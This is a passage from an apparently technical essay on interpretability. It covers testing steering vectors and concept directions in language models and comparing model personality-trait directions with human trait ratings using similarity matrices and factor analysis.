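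Two vectors can produce similar outputs if neither has much effect, so the comparison is informative only where steering clearly changes the trait. The random vectors had length 1, which is a small change if v is much longer. The table J also depends on the prompt, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

Shafran and Geva found that, in four language models, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions at a typical activation, roughly 1% of the dimensions. Most of a steering vector therefore has little effect on any one prompt. The sensitive directions varied with the context, so the overseer should compare candidate vectors on many different prompts.

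They also explain why an intervention on a real concept can fail. Let r be a list with a 1 for every word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. For a small change v, the change in the total probability of those words is approximately

sd(Jv) × sd(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations and the correlation are over the vocabulary, weighted by each word's current probability. The first term, capacity, is how strongly v affects the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept's words are very unlikely or already almost certain. The third, alignment, is whether v favours those words over others. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it.

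A failed intervention is weak evidence against a concept model if the concept could not have affected the output in that context, so the overseer should choose prompts on which the relevant words are possible but not certain. A direction that detects a concept well may not influence the output. When Shafran and Geva restricted linear probes to the directions to which the output is sensitive, steering improved by 17% to 118% depending on the model, while detection became only 3% less accurate.

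CFA makes this kind of experiment more informative because it predicts the change in each neuron as well as in the final output. Two steering vectors with the same effect on the output may affect neurons 1 to 8 differently, and the overseer can reject a vector that does not shift these neurons in proportion to their loadings.

### Matching similarity matrices

Researchers can also compare a network with human concepts by correlating two tables of similarities, as Hsu and colleagues did for psychological traits. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, did this on a much larger scale, with human data from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on traits such as cowardly–brave. Two traits count as similar if the same characters score high on both.

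For the network, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, each trait's direction was the difference between the model's average activations when it was asked to respond to everyday scenarios as a character at one end of the scale and as one at the other end. Across all 73,920 pairs of the 385 traits, the similarities of the directions correlated with the human similarities at 0.77. None of 10,000 random reorderings of the traits produced a correlation close to this. Excluding pairs from clusters of near-synonyms lowered the correlation only to 0.71.

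The character names in the prompts probably account for part of the agreement. On 220 traits for which both kinds of prompt worked, the correlation was 0.775 with a name and a trait ("You are Petyr Baelish, known for being cunning") and 0.635 with the trait alone. The names may help the model act out a trait clearly. But the researchers picked the characters whom people had rated highest and lowest on each trait. Traits that people consider similar will often share characters, and therefore prompts, which would make their directions similar too. The trait-only prompts avoid this problem, and their correlation is still high.

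Such a correlation shows that traits which go together in people's impressions tend to have similar directions in the network, but it doesn't test a particular factor structure. In the eight-neuron example, neurons correlate at 0.49 within a concept and 0.147 between concepts. If the factor correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the between-concept value would be 0.441. The table of neuron correlations for 0.9 would still correlate at exactly 1 with the table for 0.3, because each has one value for pairs within a concept and a lower one for pairs between concepts. CFA would easily distinguish them. The random reorderings don't help either, since they rule out only the hypothesis that the two tables are unrelated.

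Similarity matrices can handle hundreds of concepts at once and do not depend on the choice of axes. They suit an early, broad comparison, after which CFA can test a more specific claim.

The personality data could support such a test. Geng and colleagues ran quoted lines from 256 characters through the model. None of these characters had appeared in the prompts used to find the trait directions. Each row of the data could be a character, and each column could be the projection of that character's average activation onto one of eight trait directions. Four traits, such as warm–cold and cruel–kind, would load on a warmth factor, and the other four, such as knowledgeable–ignorant and vague–precise, on a competence factor. The factor model would have the same form as the one for the eight neurons, with 19 degrees of freedom. Researchers could first use human ratings of the other characters to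 choose the traits and test the two-factor structure in those ratings.

If the directions overlap, their projections correlate even without a shared concept, as with overlapping encoder rows in an SAE. The analysis would then partly repeat the similarity comparison. It would be better to measure each trait with several neurons chosen on other texts, and to use prompts without character names where directions are needed.

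Adding human ratings of the same 256 characters would make the test stronger. The combined model would have separate warmth and competence factors for the network and for the raters. If the network's warmth factor corresponds to the human one, the two should correlate strongly, and each should correlate less with the other source's competence factor. Psychologists call this a multitrait–multimethod design.

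Agreement on individual characters is so far only moderate. Geng and colleagues compared each character's 385 projections with the human ratings and found a median correlation of 0.33. Most of the clear failures involved characters whose speech differs from their personality. The probe scored Little John's blunt lines as cold and self-interested, although raters consider the character a warm companion. A warmth factor fitted to dialogue would therefore measure how warmly characters talk, which differs somewhat from the personality the raters were judging.
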